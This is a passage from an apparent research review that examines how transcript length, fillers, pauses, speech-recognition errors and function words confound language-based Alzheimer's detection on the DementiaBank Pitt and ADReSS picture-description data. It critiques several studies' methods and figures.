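The Pitt utterance figures are medians and the others are averages. Even so, the healthy people in Wisconsin averaged 15.7 words per utterance on the same picture for which the Pitt controls had a median of 9.1. That gap is more than ten times the gap between patients and controls in Pitt. The Wisconsin group had more schooling, a few people with very long utterances may have raised its average, and the transcribers may have divided speech differently. Whatever the reason, a cut-off in words per utterance learned from one of these datasets would make little sense in the other.

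Impairment seems to go with shorter utterances fairly consistently, but not with a lower total word count. De Lira and colleagues list earlier studies in which patients said as many words as controls, and note that the patients in three of those studies had more schooling than the patients in their own. In their data, each additional year of schooling went with about 4 more words.

Schooling could matter for ADReSS, where the groups are matched on age and sex but not on schooling. According to the figures in *Beyond Individual Features*, controls in the Pitt picture descriptions averaged about 1.4 more years of schooling than the dementia group. If each extra year went with as many extra words as in São Paulo, this difference would account for about 5 words, a third of the ADReSS gap. The São Paulo rate may not apply, because participants there averaged only about six years of schooling,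 and an extra year could have a smaller effect among people who finished high school.

### How length gets into other measures

A classifier can be sensitive to length even if nobody gives it a word count. The type-token ratio, a common measure of vocabulary, is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. If someone says, "The boy is on the stool," five of the six words are distinct, so the ratio is 0.83. If the same person goes on, "and the girl is by the sink," there are 9 distinct words out of 13 and the ratio falls to 0.69. It falls because words like "the" and "is" have to be repeated, not because the speaker's vocabulary has become poorer.

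Shorter descriptions therefore tend to have higher ratios, which can hide vocabulary loss in patients who say little. Mueller and colleagues suggest that varying transcript lengths may explain why they found no link between impairment and their measure of word diversity, which includes this ratio. One remedy is to compute the ratio within every run of, say, 40 consecutive words and average the results.

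Someone who talks for longer will usually say "the" more often, so word counts partly reflect how long a person spoke. Rates avoid this problem but are unstable in short transcripts. In a 20-word transcript, a single "um" is the difference between a rate of 0% and 5%.

Many acoustic features also depend on length. Luz and colleagues extracted 14,361 of them from each piece of audio and removed just over half because their correlation with the piece's duration exceeded 0.2 in either direction. They also tested a separate set of 13 timing measures, which covered speech and pause durations, speech rate and the number of vocalisations. Across five kinds of classifier, the timing measures averaged 60% accuracy on the test set, about the same as the best of the large acoustic sets (61%) and well below the language measures (72%), so timing carries some information but much less than the words do.

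The amount of text a language model receives at once can also affect its performance. Jiang, Zhou and Parde (2026), in *What Do LLMs Know About Alzheimer's Disease?*, trained a small model on the Pitt corpus and two collections of interviews and other speech. They cut the text into chunks of at most 1,024 or 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). With the smaller chunks, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.83 on Pitt and also rose on the other two collections.

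Jiang and colleagues argue that chunks of similar length help the model learn. That may be right, but a 100-word picture description should fit within either limit, so much of the gain on Pitt may have come indirectly, from cutting up the longer texts in the training data. Their Pitt data also seem to include the patient-only tasks, because they describe roughly 1,290 transcripts as Cookie Theft descriptions and the corpus has only 552 of those. The experiment shows that changing how transcripts are cut can change a score by 0.14 with the same speakers and diagnoses, but not that the model used length to classify them.

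### Kurdi's test of length and vocabulary

*Morphological Simplification in Alzheimer's Disease* (Kurdi, 2026) examined whether morphological differences between patients' and controls' speech were by-products of length and vocabulary. Morphology is the internal structure of words, such as the "-ing" in "drying". Kurdi used the ADReSS transcripts and first removed the interviewer's remaining speech, which amounted to 3,374 words across 143 of the 156 transcripts. That was about a sixth of all the text, by Kurdi's word counts. A classifier trained on those transcripts without this step is partly classifying the interviewer's speech.

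After the cleaning, patients averaged 97.5 words and controls 112.1. Both figures are about 7 words higher than Phelps and colleagues reported for the same people, presumably because the two teams prepared the text and counted words differently.

The groups differed on 19 of 38 morphological measures. Patients used fewer suffixes and shorter nouns and verbs. They were less likely to say that the mother "is drying" the dishes and more likely to use the past tense. This gives some support to the participle difference in the 2018 Cookie Theft clusters. Patients used more past tense even though everyone described the same picture, so the tense differences Wen and colleagues found in the full corpus may not come entirely from the story recall task.

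Kurdi then built a model without morphological features, using only age, sex, transcript length, lexical diversity (measured in 40-word runs) and how common the speaker's content words are in everyday English. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on some of the speakers and tests it on the rest, its AUC was 0.754. Adding morphological features raised this to 0.801, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). On the separate test set of 48 people, adding them raised the AUC from 0.698 to 0.734, a difference that could also easily be due to chance.

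The simple model's score of 0.754 probably came mostly from patients' use of more common words, not from length. Applying the earlier formula to Kurdi's averages gives an AUC of about 0.69 for word frequency and about 0.56 for both length and diversity. Age and sex can't have contributed much on their own, because the groups match on both. Heavier use of common words is also what one would expect from people who have trouble finding less common ones.

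The morphological differences can be real even though they improved the classifier only slightly. Eight of the 19 remained significant after adjustment for all five variables, including the use of suffixes, the length of verbs and the shift from "is drying" towards the past tense. Of the other 11, some shrank by 40% to 70%, including the difference in prefix use, while a few barely changed and narrowly missed significance. A real difference between groups can add little to a classifier if other measures already separate most of the same people, and 156 speakers are too few to detect a small improvement.

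Kurdi also recalculated every measure from only the first 50 words of each transcript. The differences between patients and controls correlated 0.90 with those from the full transcripts, and all 19 kept their direction. This is good evidence that longer control transcripts didn't create the differences, though some agreement was inevitable because the average transcript has only about 105 words, and the first 50 are nearly half of it.

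The classification scores need more caution. Kurdi tried 1,344 combinations of classifier, ranking method and number of features on the 48 test speakers. The median macro-F1 was 0.67 and the best was 0.85, which Kurdi calls an optimistic upper bound. With that many attempts, some combination was likely to suit those 48 people by luck. When Kurdi chose the combination by cross-validation on the training speakers and tested it once, macro-F1 was 0.62, which is a fairer guide to how the method would do on new patients. A model with only length, diversity and word frequency scored 0.65 on the same test speakers.

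Performance was even worse when Kurdi applied the ADReSS models to 291 sessions from DementiaBank's Delaware corpus, which compares people with mild cognitive impairment and controls on several tasks. Most of the models had a macro-F1 between 0.32 and 0.41, and the cross-validated ones had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.56, which is about chance. The models labelled most sessions as impaired. The Delaware sessions are longer and include retelling a story, so nearly everyone uses the past tense, and a rule that treats past tense as a warning sign will also flag healthy people.

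The direction of the differences carried over to other data better than the models did. In the Delaware data, 13 of the 19 differences had the same direction as in ADReSS, though that many could occur by chance. Kurdi also compared passages from Iris Murdoch's early novels with passages from her last, which she wrote when she was probably developing Alzheimer's disease. Only 5 of the 19 matched there, but a novelist's edited prose is very different from a spoken description of a kitchen.

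### Should researchers adjust for length?

Short speech may be a symptom of dementia, since someone who can't find the words, or loses track of what remains to be described, may well stop early. In São Paulo, mild patients and controls still differed by about 61 words after adjustment for age, sex and schooling. But length also depends heavily on prompts and transcribers.

Suppose the disease makes people name the boy, the stool and the sink but stop before they say what anyone is doing. Their descriptions will be short and contain few verbs ending in "-ing". If a researcher adjusts for length, the analysis in effect compares patients and controls who said about the same amount, which means unusually talkative patients and unusually terse controls. This removes part of the disease's effect, so the difference in verbs shrinks, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it was only an effect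 of length.

If patients say less because they had less schooling or a less encouraging examiner, adjusting for word count is right, and not adjusting would attribute the effect of schooling or the examiner to dementia. No statistical test on the transcripts alone can determine whether dementia or these other factors shortened the speech, because the word count would be the same either way.

Evidence is mixed on whether a low word count is a symptom of dementia. De Lira and colleagues found no further drop in word count between mild and moderate disease, although the amount of information in the descriptions kept falling. *The Discourse Profile in Corticobasal Syndrome* notes that patients with Alzheimer's disease may need more words, or more time, to convey the same information. The disease may therefore make some patients say less and others ramble, and the two effects would partly cancel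 out in an average.

Schooling is a safer variable to adjust for, because people finish it decades before the disease could affect it. Kurdi's model adjusts for length, diversity and word frequency, all of which the disease might change, but not for schooling, the most obvious difference that ADReSS leaves unmatched. Adjusting for the first three could make its results too low, while omitting schooling could make them too high. Adjusting for schooling and reporting the results with and without length would at least show how much they depend on adjusting for length.

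Following the same people over time avoids much of the problem, since their schooling and lifelong habits stay the same. When Mueller and colleagues did this, utterances became longer over the two years in both groups, by 1.3 words in the impaired group and 2.0 in the healthy one, a difference that was not significant. Two years may be too short to see a decline in people with such slight impairment, but so far the Wisconsin data show only that the impaired group used shorter utterances than the healthy group, and not that utterances shorten over time in the same people.

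## Do "uh" and "um" indicate dementia?

The 2018 saliency map highlighted both fillers in a patient's utterance. Alzheimer's disease can make it hard to find words, so there is good reason to expect fillers in patients' speech. Speakers can also use fillers to give themselves time to plan what to say next.

Healthy people also say "uh", whether out of habit, because they are speaking a second language, or because they are nervous. Nervousness is a particular problem because anyone who fears a dementia diagnosis has reason to be nervous during the test, whether or not they have the disease. The examiner can also make a difference, since one who waits through a long silence may hear an "um" that a more talkative examiner would have cut off.

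### Counting fillers in patients and controls

*Disfluencies and Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Language Models for Detection of Alzheimer's Disease* (Yuan, Bian and colleagues, 2020) found that patients said "um" much less often than "uh". A longer version of the study, *Pauses for Detection of Alzheimer's Disease* (Yuan, Cai and colleagues), gives the counts for the 108 people in the ADReSS training set.

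| Group | "uh" | "um" | Total | Share that were "um" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 controls | 130 | 51 | 181 | 28% |
| 54 patients | 183 | 20 | 203 | 10% |

Controls used an average of 3.4 fillers each and patients used 3.8, a small difference. The gap in rates is wider because patients said less. Based on the average ADReSS transcript lengths given earlier (105 words for controls and 90 for patients), controls produced about 3.2 fillers per 100 words and patients about 4.2.

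The groups differ much more in which of the two sounds they use. The 2018 network seemed to treat both as signs of Alzheimer's disease, but based on these counts, an "um" should push a classifier slightly towards "control".

A gap of 51 to 20 would be very unlikely by chance if every "um" were an independent event, but people who say "um" once tend to say it again. Yuan and colleagues give totals by group, not by speaker, so their figures don't show whether a few controls with the habit account for most of the difference.

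*Utilising speech-derived biomarkers to detect Alzheimer's disease with BERT-based language models* (Khanna, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared 243 of the Pitt picture descriptions from patients with 243 from controls. The number of disfluencies (fillers and fragments of abandoned words) did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.248). With groups of this size, that p-value implies an AUC within about 0.03 of chance.

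This null result doesn't rule out a difference in "um". Khanna and colleagues counted "uh" and "um" together, so the total can stay the same if patients say more of one and less of the other. They also compared counts instead of rates, so patients look more fluent if they say less overall.

A low share of "um" doesn't seem to be a general feature of speech in dementia. *WhisperD* (Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons, 2025) reports 1,699 instances of "uh" and 614 of "um" in recordings of people with dementia from the Pitt corpus and two smaller collections. "Um" made up 27% of these fillers, almost the same share as among the ADReSS controls. The comparison is rough because the recordings include other tasks and some conversations with a robot.

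### Why would patients say "um" less?

Linguists disagree about whether speakers produce fillers intentionally. Yuan and colleagues suggest that "uh" is mostly a sign of hesitation, while "um" is more like a word that the speaker has to retrieve. Hesitation increases with mental effort, nervousness and poor working memory. They cite studies in which autistic children and people who were lying also said "um" less, and suggest that people with Alzheimer's disease may have trouble retrieving "um".

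They present this as a hypothesis for others to test, but there is a reason to doubt it. Kurdi found that patients in ADReSS rely more on common words than controls do, and "um" is among the easiest and most familiar words. A disease that spares words like "thing" is therefore unlikely to make "um" hard to find.

Age and sex also affect the choice between "uh" and "um". According to research that Yuan and colleagues cite, women and younger people favour "um" more than men and older people do. The ADReSS groups are matched on age and sex, so neither can easily explain the gap between them. Age could matter in the wider Pitt corpus, where the patients that Khanna and colleagues studied averaged 72 years and the controls 65.

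We can't tell from these data whether people switch from "um" to "uh" as they get older or whether younger generations say "um" more and keep the habit. If the difference is generational, a classifier trained on people who entered a study in the 1980s will be used on more and more patients who say "um", and may treat it as a sign of health.

The number of fillers may also be less useful than what happens after them. University of Miami's *Post-Pause Speech Patterns Help Detect Mild Cognitive Impairment* describes a model that combined the delay after a filler in demanding tasks with the use of more common words after pauses in easier tasks. The model's AUC was 0.79. Counting fillers doesn't distinguish someone who says "uh" and carries on at once from someone who says "uh" and then stops, though the second person may be having more trouble.

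### How Yuan and colleagues reached 89.6%

Yuan and colleagues also built a classifier that was 89.6% accurate on the ADReSS test set, compared with 75% for the organisers' baseline. The experiment tested silent pauses, not fillers, although the title of the 2020 paper begins with "Disfluencies".

The team first removed punctuation and comments from the transcripts, leaving the spoken words, including "uh" and "um". They then used a program called a forced aligner to match each word to its place in the recording, and measured the silences between words. They ignored silences of under 50 milliseconds and marked the rest with punctuation. A comma stood for a pause of less than half a second, a full stop for one of half a second to two seconds, and three dots for anything longer. If a speaker paused for three seconds between "the" and "stool", the network would receive "the … stool".

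They then trained BERT and a similar network, ERNIE, on the results. With so few speakers, chance had a large effect on training. In cross-validation, the same ERNIE set-up scored from 78% to 87%, depending only on the random numbers used. The team therefore trained each version 35 times and combined the 35 networks' predictions by vote.

| Network | Pauses in the text | Controls correct, of 24 | Patients correct, of 24 | Accuracy |
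|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | no | 23 | 16 | 81.3% |
| BERT | yes | 23 | 18 | 85.4% |
| ERNIE | no | 23 | 18 | 85.4% |
| ERNIE | yes | 23 | 20 | 89.6% |

Adding pauses helped each network to recognise two more patients. That is a small gain to rely on, though ERNIE's accuracy after voting also rose in cross-validation on the training speakers, from 83.6% to 85.4%. The 89.6% accuracy is uncertain, since 43 correct answers out of 48 give a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 95%.

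Yuan and colleagues kept the fillers in every version of the text, so their results can't show how much "uh" and "um" contributed.

### What happens when researchers remove the fillers?

Khanna and colleagues tested whether including fillers helps classifiers detect dementia. They prepared five versions of their 486 transcripts: one with fillers and fragments, one with long pauses, one with marks for unintelligible words, one with all of these and one with none. They then trained three BERT-family networks on each version. The average macro-F1 was 0.806 with none of the extras and 0.800 with fillers and fragments, so including the fillers did not help.

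Long pauses raised the average to 0.833. The number of long pauses didn't differ significantly between patients and controls, so Khanna and colleagues argue that the networks used the position of the pauses. That is plausible, but the overall difference among the five versions was only just significant (p = 0.048).

Their scores may also all be too high. They treat the 243 control descriptions as coming from 243 participants, although about 100 people produced them. If they split the data by file rather than by speaker, some test speakers also appeared in the training data. This should matter less for comparing the five versions, because it affects all of them.

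*The Impact of Pause and Filler Words Encoding on Dementia Detection* (Soleimani, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports an apparently much larger effect. The study used 548 Pitt descriptions, 305 of them from patients. When the text contained no pause codes, a more elaborate encoding of the fillers raised BERT's accuracy from 53% to 84%.

That jump probably has little to do with fillers. Their baseline network, which had neither pauses nor fillers, was 56% accurate, the same as labelling everyone a patient. Khanna and colleagues got far better results from similar text without fillers, so the baseline had probably failed to train properly. Soleimani and colleagues also raised its accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points without fillers or pauses, using contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent texts with the same label similarly. Keeping the fillers as well added about one more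 point.

They tried 16 ways of encoding pauses. With two of these, the network's accuracy was close to chance unless the fillers were encoded too. Across the other 14, accuracy averaged 82.6% without fillers and 83.0% with them. The more elaborate filler encoding, which also listed and counted the fillers at the end of the text, averaged 83.0% too.

Farzana, Deshpande and Parde (2022), in *How You Say It Matters*, found a clearer drop when they instead deleted repetitions, such as the extra "the" in "the the cabinet door", and retracings, in which a speaker backs up to correct something. In the ADReSS training set, patients produced 238 of these and controls 127. BERT's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 78.7% after the deletions, a difference of about six speakers out of 108.

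Deleting only the repetitions (79.7%) or only the retracings (78.7%) lowered the score nearly as much as deleting both. Results varied by two or three points between training runs, so the experiment can't show which kind matters more. Deleting repetitions makes a patient's speech look more fluent, but it also raises the type-token ratio, which makes the vocabulary look more varied.

| What the text contained | Score without it | Score with it |
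|---|---|---|
| Fillers and word fragments | 0.806 (macro-F1) | 0.800 |
| Fillers, alongside 14 pause encodings | 82.6% (accuracy) | 83.0% |
| Repetitions and retracings | 78.7% (accuracy) | 84.3% |
| Long pauses | 0.806 (macro-F1) | 0.833 |
| Pauses of three lengths, ERNIE | 83.6% (accuracy) | 85.4% |

All these scores come from cross-validation. They suggest that a classifier can do well on the Cookie Theft task without "uh" and "um". But the researchers retrained their networks for each version of the text, so a network trained without fillers had to learn other cues. A network trained with fillers might still rely on them, and could then do badly if they were removed.

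### How fillers disappear from transcripts

Fillers can easily disappear, because several people and programs handle the speech before the classifier receives it.

A transcriber first has to write the filler down and mark it. The marking varies even within the Pitt data. In Farzana and colleagues' examples, "&uh" is a filler and "&c" is a false start on the word "curved". Khanna and colleagues describe a format in which fillers begin with "&-" and fragments with "&+". A cleaning program that searches for "&-" would miss the fillers in the first format.

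Researchers then decide which parts of the transcripts to keep. Yuan and colleagues left the fillers in as ordinary words, while Soleimani and colleagues deleted them in most of their first experiments. Two teams that both trained BERT on Cookie Theft transcripts may therefore have used quite different texts.

In a clinic, a speech recogniser would probably replace the transcriber. Akinrintoyo and colleagues tested four sizes of Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI designed to produce clean text. On speech from people with dementia, it kept only 4% to 7% of the fillers. Sometimes it merged a filler into the next word and got both wrong, turning "uh distinct" into "staked". After the team trained Whisper further on dementia speech with transcripts that included the fillers, the four sizes kept 33% to 72% of them.

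If a patient says "uh" four times while describing the picture, a careful human transcript will include all four. Standard Whisper will usually omit them all, and one of the retrained versions might keep one, two or three. A classifier that learned from human transcripts to associate "uh" with dementia will therefore give this patient a lower dementia score from Whisper's text than from the human transcript. Whisper's text contains almost no "uh"s, so a classifier trained on it will respond unpredictably to a human transcript full of them.

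Recognition errors affect much more than fillers. Farzana and colleagues ran the ADReSS recordings through a Google recogniser. In one case, it turned "and um that's uh that's about all I can see" into "not all I can see", which drops both fillers and the repetition and changes the meaning. Overall, the recogniser's error rate was 79% on disfluent words and 50% on the rest. BERT's accuracy was 84.3% with human transcripts but 67.0% with the recogniser's, where it correctly classified only about half of the controls.

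That loss of 17 percentage points is about three times the loss from deleting repetitions and retracings. Missing fillers may have contributed, but they mattered little in the other experiments, so errors in ordinary words probably caused most of the loss.

### Can recognition errors make a classifier more accurate?

Newer recognisers do much better, and classifiers have sometimes been more accurate on their transcripts than on human ones. *Beyond Manual Transcripts* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 recognisers on ADReSS, each before and after further training on other DementiaBank recordings. A classifier that used BERT embeddings averaged 81.7% accuracy on the human transcripts and 84.6% on the best of the 36 automatic sets.

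Liu and colleagues suggest that the recognisers' errors may provide useful cues. But the gain of 2.9 percentage points is small, equivalent to between one and two people in a test set of 48. Of the 36 automatic versions, seven beat the human transcripts, two tied and 27 did worse. With that many attempts, a few could easily win by luck, though luck may not be the whole explanation, since six of the seven came from versions of Whisper.

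Recognition errors in general didn't help the classifier. The further training lowered every recogniser's error rate, and the classifier's average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 80.0%. If any errors help, they must be of particular kinds.

Liu and colleagues compared the features that their classifiers gave most attention to. Patients' automatic transcripts had fewer words, shorter sentences and higher shares of fillers and repetitions than the human transcripts. The share of fillers can rise without the recogniser transcribing any extra ones. If a patient says 90 words, four of them fillers, the share is 4.4%. If the recogniser misses 20 mumbled words but keeps the fillers, the share rises to 5.7%.

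If Alzheimer's disease makes speech less distinct, a speech recogniser's errors could be a crude measure of that. The Google recogniser that Farzana and colleagues used made errors on 53% of patients' fluent words and 47% of controls'. Human transcribers also had more trouble with patients. Khanna and colleagues counted an average of 0.38 unintelligible stretches per patient transcript and 0.17 per control transcript.

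But a speech recogniser can also miss words because of an unfamiliar accent, loose dentures or a cheap microphone. ADReSS reduces some of these problems by matching its groups and cleaning its audio, but a clinic can't match its patients this way. A classifier that treats missing words as a sign of dementia could label a healthy person as ill because of a strong accent.

The errors also differ between versions of the software. After further training, Whisper large v2 gave the best result, 84.6%. The next version, large v3, made fewer transcription errors but gave only 79.2%. A hospital that installed the newer version could get better transcripts but a worse dementia test. Unclear speech may be a marker of dementia, but a classifier that relies on how one version of Whisper mistranscribes it is using a shortcut.

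Automatic transcription can introduce another shortcut if the transcript includes the examiner's words. Samanta (2026), in *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection*, trained simple word-based classifiers on 166 recordings from ADReSSo, the 2021 successor to ADReSS. Replacing Whisper base with the larger Whisper small raised the best classifier's balanced accuracy from 73.5% to 78.5%. Samanta attributes the gain to better transcription, which fits the error rates Liu and colleagues measured on ADReSS (58% for Whisper base and 50% for Whisper small).

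The words that counted towards Alzheimer's disease included "tell", "going", "picture" and "okay", and the pairs "tell going" and "going picture". Samanta interprets such words as signs of vagueness and hesitation. They also look very much like the examiner's request in DementiaBank's current script: "tell me everything you see going on in this picture". Samanta's software dropped common words before counting pairs, which would reduce the request to roughly "tell going picture", and that contains both pairs.

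Samanta passed each recording to Whisper and describes no step that removes the examiner's speech. If the examiner's words stayed in, they would make up a larger share of the transcript when a patient said little and appear more often when a patient needed a second prompt. Samanta could check this by removing the examiner's speech from the audio and retraining the classifier.

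## What do determiners and other function words reveal?

Karlekar and colleagues took "the" and "that" as signs of healthy speech because those words stood out in one control's utterance. The clinical literature seems to suggest the opposite. For example, *The Discourse Profile in Corticobasal Syndrome* lists more closed-class (function) words, which include "the" and "that", among the effects of Alzheimer's disease. Both claims could be true, because function words include both determiners and pronouns, and people who have trouble finding nouns should use fewer determiners and more pronouns.

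### One scene, described twice

Suppose one person says of the Cookie Theft picture, "The boy is taking the cookies," and another says, "He's taking them."

| | "The boy is taking the cookies" | "He's taking them" |
|---|---|---|
| Words, with "he's" as two | 6 | 4 |
| Nouns | 2 | 0 |
| Pronouns | 0 | 2 |
| Determiners | 2 | 0 |
| All function words | 3 | 3 |
| Function words, as a share of all words | 50% | 75% |

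Each pronoun in the second description replaces a noun and its "the", so the number of function words stays the same, but their share rises because the description is shorter. Measuring only the share would reveal a real difference between the speakers, but not that the second one never said "the".

The shares also depend on treating "he's" as two words. *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize* (2026) warns that measures of word use are sensitive to how software divides text into words, and to the wording of the prompt. "That" is also hard to classify because it is a determiner in "that boy", a pronoun in "that's falling" and a conjunction in "she hasn't noticed that the sink is full".

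"He's taking them" isn't necessarily a symptom, either. The examiner can see the picture too, so "he" is clear if the speaker points at the boy, but a transcript of only the words doesn't show the pointing.

### Do patients use more pronouns?

Phelps and colleagues found that patients in ADReSS used an average of 1.10 pronouns per noun, compared with 0.60 for controls (p = 0.001). With 78 people in each group, that p-value implies a gap of about half a standard deviation. This is larger than the gap in transcript length (0.30 standard deviations), but the groups still overlap a lot.

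An average of pronoun-to-noun ratios can also mislead, because one person who says very few nouns can raise it a lot. If nine patients out of ten had a ratio of 0.6, like the controls, and the tenth had a ratio of 6, the average would be 1.14. Pronouns as a share of nouns and pronouns together would be a safer measure. It can't exceed 1, and it can be calculated even when a speaker uses no nouns, as in "He's taking them", where the ratio would require dividing by zero.

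In their conference poster *Linguistic Cues to Dementia in Spontaneous Speech*, Williams and Ireland also found more pronouns and fewer articles ("the", "a" and "an") in Pitt picture descriptions from people with dementia. They used simple group comparisons, which don't adjust for the differences in age and schooling, but their two printed examples are useful. The speaker with dementia says, "She's uh running the water over," and later, "She's she's step in the water." The control says, "The mother is washing dishes and she's obviously thinking of something else."

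Both speakers say "she". The control has just mentioned the mother, so a reader knows who "she" is, but nothing in the other example identifies her. A pronoun count doesn't capture this difference. It also counts "she's she's" as two pronouns, although the second repeats the first and doesn't replace another noun.

Other pronouns have little to do with finding nouns. A patient who tells the examiner, "I don't know what else you want me to tell you," uses several pronouns and no nouns, but is talking about the task. Counting only third-person pronouns such as "he", "it" and "them" would come closer to measuring trouble finding nouns.

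Replacing nouns with pronouns can hide a difference in vocabulary. Phelps and colleagues found almost no difference between the ADReSS groups in how common their words were (p = 0.46), whereas Kurdi found that patients' words were more common. Phelps and colleagues seem to have averaged over all words, while Kurdi used only content words. Saying "them" instead of "the cookies" removes a rare word, "cookies", but also removes "the", one of the most common words in English, so the two losses partly cancel out in an average over all words.

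### Do patients say "the" less as the disease gets worse?

Comparing patients with controls in the Pitt corpus mixes the effects of disease with those of age and schooling. Flick and Ostrand (2025), in *Automatically Calculated Context-Sensitive Features of Connected Speech Improve Prediction of Impairment*, avoided part of this problem by also comparing patients with one another. They used 176 Cookie Theft descriptions from 127 people with probable or possible Alzheimer's disease, excluding descriptions under 50 words. Each speaker took the Mini-Mental State Examination at the same visit, and scores ranged from 1 to 30.

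Patients with lower scores said "the" less often (r = 0.32) and used fewer nouns (r = 0.24). Both correlations are modest, with "the" accounting for about 10% of the variation in scores (r²) and nouns for about 6%. Pronouns were not among the features that correlated significantly with the score.

Flick and Ostrand adjusted for length by dividing each count by the square root of the number of words, which only partly removes the effect of length. Someone who says "the" 10 times in 100 words gets 10/10 = 1.0, while someone who says it 5 times in 50 words gets 5/7.1 = 0.7, although "the" makes up a tenth of the words in both cases. If milder patients talk more, they will seem to use "the" more even if they use it at the same rate.

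They also used principal components analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together, and the results suggest that length isn't the main explanation. In one group, "the" and nouns went up while pronouns and empty words such as "thing" went down, as in the two invented descriptions. Total word count had almost no weight in this group (0.03), yet patients with a higher combined score for these features also did better on the Mini-Mental State Examination (correlation 0.38).

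"A" and "an" had almost no weight there either (−0.02), which is puzzling if article use depends only on noun use. Perhaps patients use fewer of these articles because they use fewer nouns, but also say "a boy" or "a thing" where others would say "the boy" or "the stool". Flick and Ostrand cite earlier studies in which patients used "a" and "an" more than healthy people did. A measure that combines all articles could therefore miss a shift from "the" to "a".

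"The" tracked the test scores slightly more closely than nouns did (0.32 versus 0.24), whereas we would expect it to track them less closely if it were only a by-product of nouns. The difference could easily be chance, but it leaves open the possibility that "the" carries some information of its own. People generally say "the" when they have a particular thing in mind and expect the listener to know which one, and dementia could impair both abilities.

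### Does context help?

A word count treats "he" the same way wherever it occurs. Flick and Ostrand therefore added surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is after the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word in its context)

If a language model gives "cookies" a probability of 1/4 after "the boy is taking the", the word's surprisal is 2 bits. If the speaker instead says "ladder", which the model gives a probability of 1/256, the surprisal is 8 bits. Flick and Ostrand got the probabilities from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and used the median and spread of each speaker's surprisal values.

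They then compared how much of the variation in test scores different sets of features explained. The figures below are adjusted R², which penalizes the use of more features.

| Features in the model | First available visits (127) | All visits (176) |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and schooling | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| The same, plus 12 word-level features | 23.2% | 25.9% |
| The same, plus surprisal | 26.4% | 31.8% |

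The word-level features include nouns, pronouns, "the", "a" and total words. Age, sex and schooling explain very little of the variation among these patients, so they are unlikely to account for much of what the word features add. Adding surprisal helped both for all visits and for first visits alone, but the result for all visits looks stronger than it is because Flick and Ostrand treated repeat visits by one person as independent. For first visits alone, the gain was about three percentage points (p = 0.036). Adding features based on the words after fillers, instead of surprisal, did not improve on the word-level features.

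Surprisal doesn't solve the problem of unclear pronouns, because it was calculated with GPT-2 from only the previous 12 tokens. It couldn't reflect whether the speaker had introduced the boy 20 words earlier. Flick and Ostrand also found that speakers had broken off, repeated or corrected many of the most surprising words, as in "There's a lit-, a girl, young girl". Surprisal may therefore overlap a good deal with the repetitions and retracings that Farzana and colleagues deleted in their experiment.

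A simple classifier using all 17 language features and no demographic ones separated patients from controls with 79.2% accuracy, or 75.4% when each person contributed only one description. The second figure is safer because Flick and Ostrand describe no step to keep the same speaker's visits from appearing in both the training and test data. Both figures come from the features combined, so they don't measure how much "the" contributed.

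### Two results that seem to disagree

*The Case of the Cookie Jar* (Fromm, Dalton and colleagues, 2024) found no difference in function words between people with probable Alzheimer's disease, people with mild cognitive impairment and controls. The study used a core lexicon, a list of words people typically say when describing a particular picture, here Cookie Theft. Both impaired groups used fewer of the listed nouns and verbs than controls.

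If their study used the same data as a student poster by three of its co-authors, a small sample is unlikely to explain the null result. Brick, Hill and Olaiya, in *Use of Language to Identify Stages of Dementia*, list 243 controls, 234 people with probable Alzheimer's disease and 41 with mild cognitive impairment. (These are probably counts of descriptions, not people, since 243 is the number of control descriptions in the Pitt corpus.)

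But a core lexicon score usually counts how many of the listed words a speaker uses, regardless of how often they use each one. Someone who says "the" once gets the same credit as someone who says it 12 times, and almost everyone who describes a picture in English says it at least once. If the list contains both articles and pronouns, gains in one could also offset losses in the other. Fromm and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against a general change in function words, but patients could still be saying "the" less often.

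The 2018 clusters count more directly against the idea that "the" is a sign of health, since the share of determiners was 14% in the patient cluster for Cookie Theft and 13% in the control clusters.

The result changes slightly if we divide determiners by nouns. The patient cluster had 7 determiners for every 10 nouns (14% determiners, 20% nouns), while the three control clusters had about 9, 10 and 9. Some patients may have listed things without an article, as in "cookies, stool, water", and the network may have detected this. I wouldn't put much weight on this, since it comes from one patient cluster and rounded figures. The ratio can also fall without anyone omitting an article, because a phrase like "the cookie jar" has two nouns and one determiner.

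### Pictures call for "the"

The Cookie Theft task tends to elicit the word "the" because the speaker and examiner can both see the picture, and the obvious way to describe it is to name what it shows, one thing after another: the boy, the stool, the sink. Someone chatting about a daughter's new job will mostly say "she" and "I", and has little reason to list objects.

*Semantic Measures of Older Adults' Spoken Language Varies based on Discourse Task* (Saylor, Johnson and colleagues) compared six speaking tasks in 95 older adults, 61 of whom had mild cognitive impairment. Pronouns as a share of all nouns and pronouns differed by about two standard deviations between retelling Cinderella and the task about making a sandwich. That is roughly four times the gap in pronoun use between patients and controls in ADReSS, although the two studies used slightly different measures. A cut-off learned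 from one task could therefore label almost everyone, or almost nobody, as impaired in another.

The researchers found no significant change in the difference between impaired and unimpaired people from task to task. With only 34 unimpaired people, they could have missed a moderate change. Still, a pronoun measure might work in several tasks if researchers compared each speaker with healthy people doing the same task.

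Evidence from freer speech, which doesn't depend on people naming the objects in a drawing, supports a loss of nouns. In *Lexical-semantic properties of verbs and nouns used in conversation*, Williams, Theys and McAuliffe (2023) compared conversations with 12 patients and 12 controls. The patients used fewer nouns and showed signs of relying more on pronouns. *Automated free speech analysis reveals distinct markers of Alzheimer's and frontotemporal dementia* also reports that patients' share of nouns was more than one standard deviation lower, but their share of verbs was similar. Both studies are small.

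The task may also explain why the 2018 network responded to "the". Only patients did the animal-naming task, and someone naming animals says "cat, dog, elephant", without articles. In the full Pitt corpus, "the" therefore helps to distinguish a picture description from a list of animals, which makes the label "control" more likely even if Alzheimer's disease has no effect on articles.

### Languages without "the"

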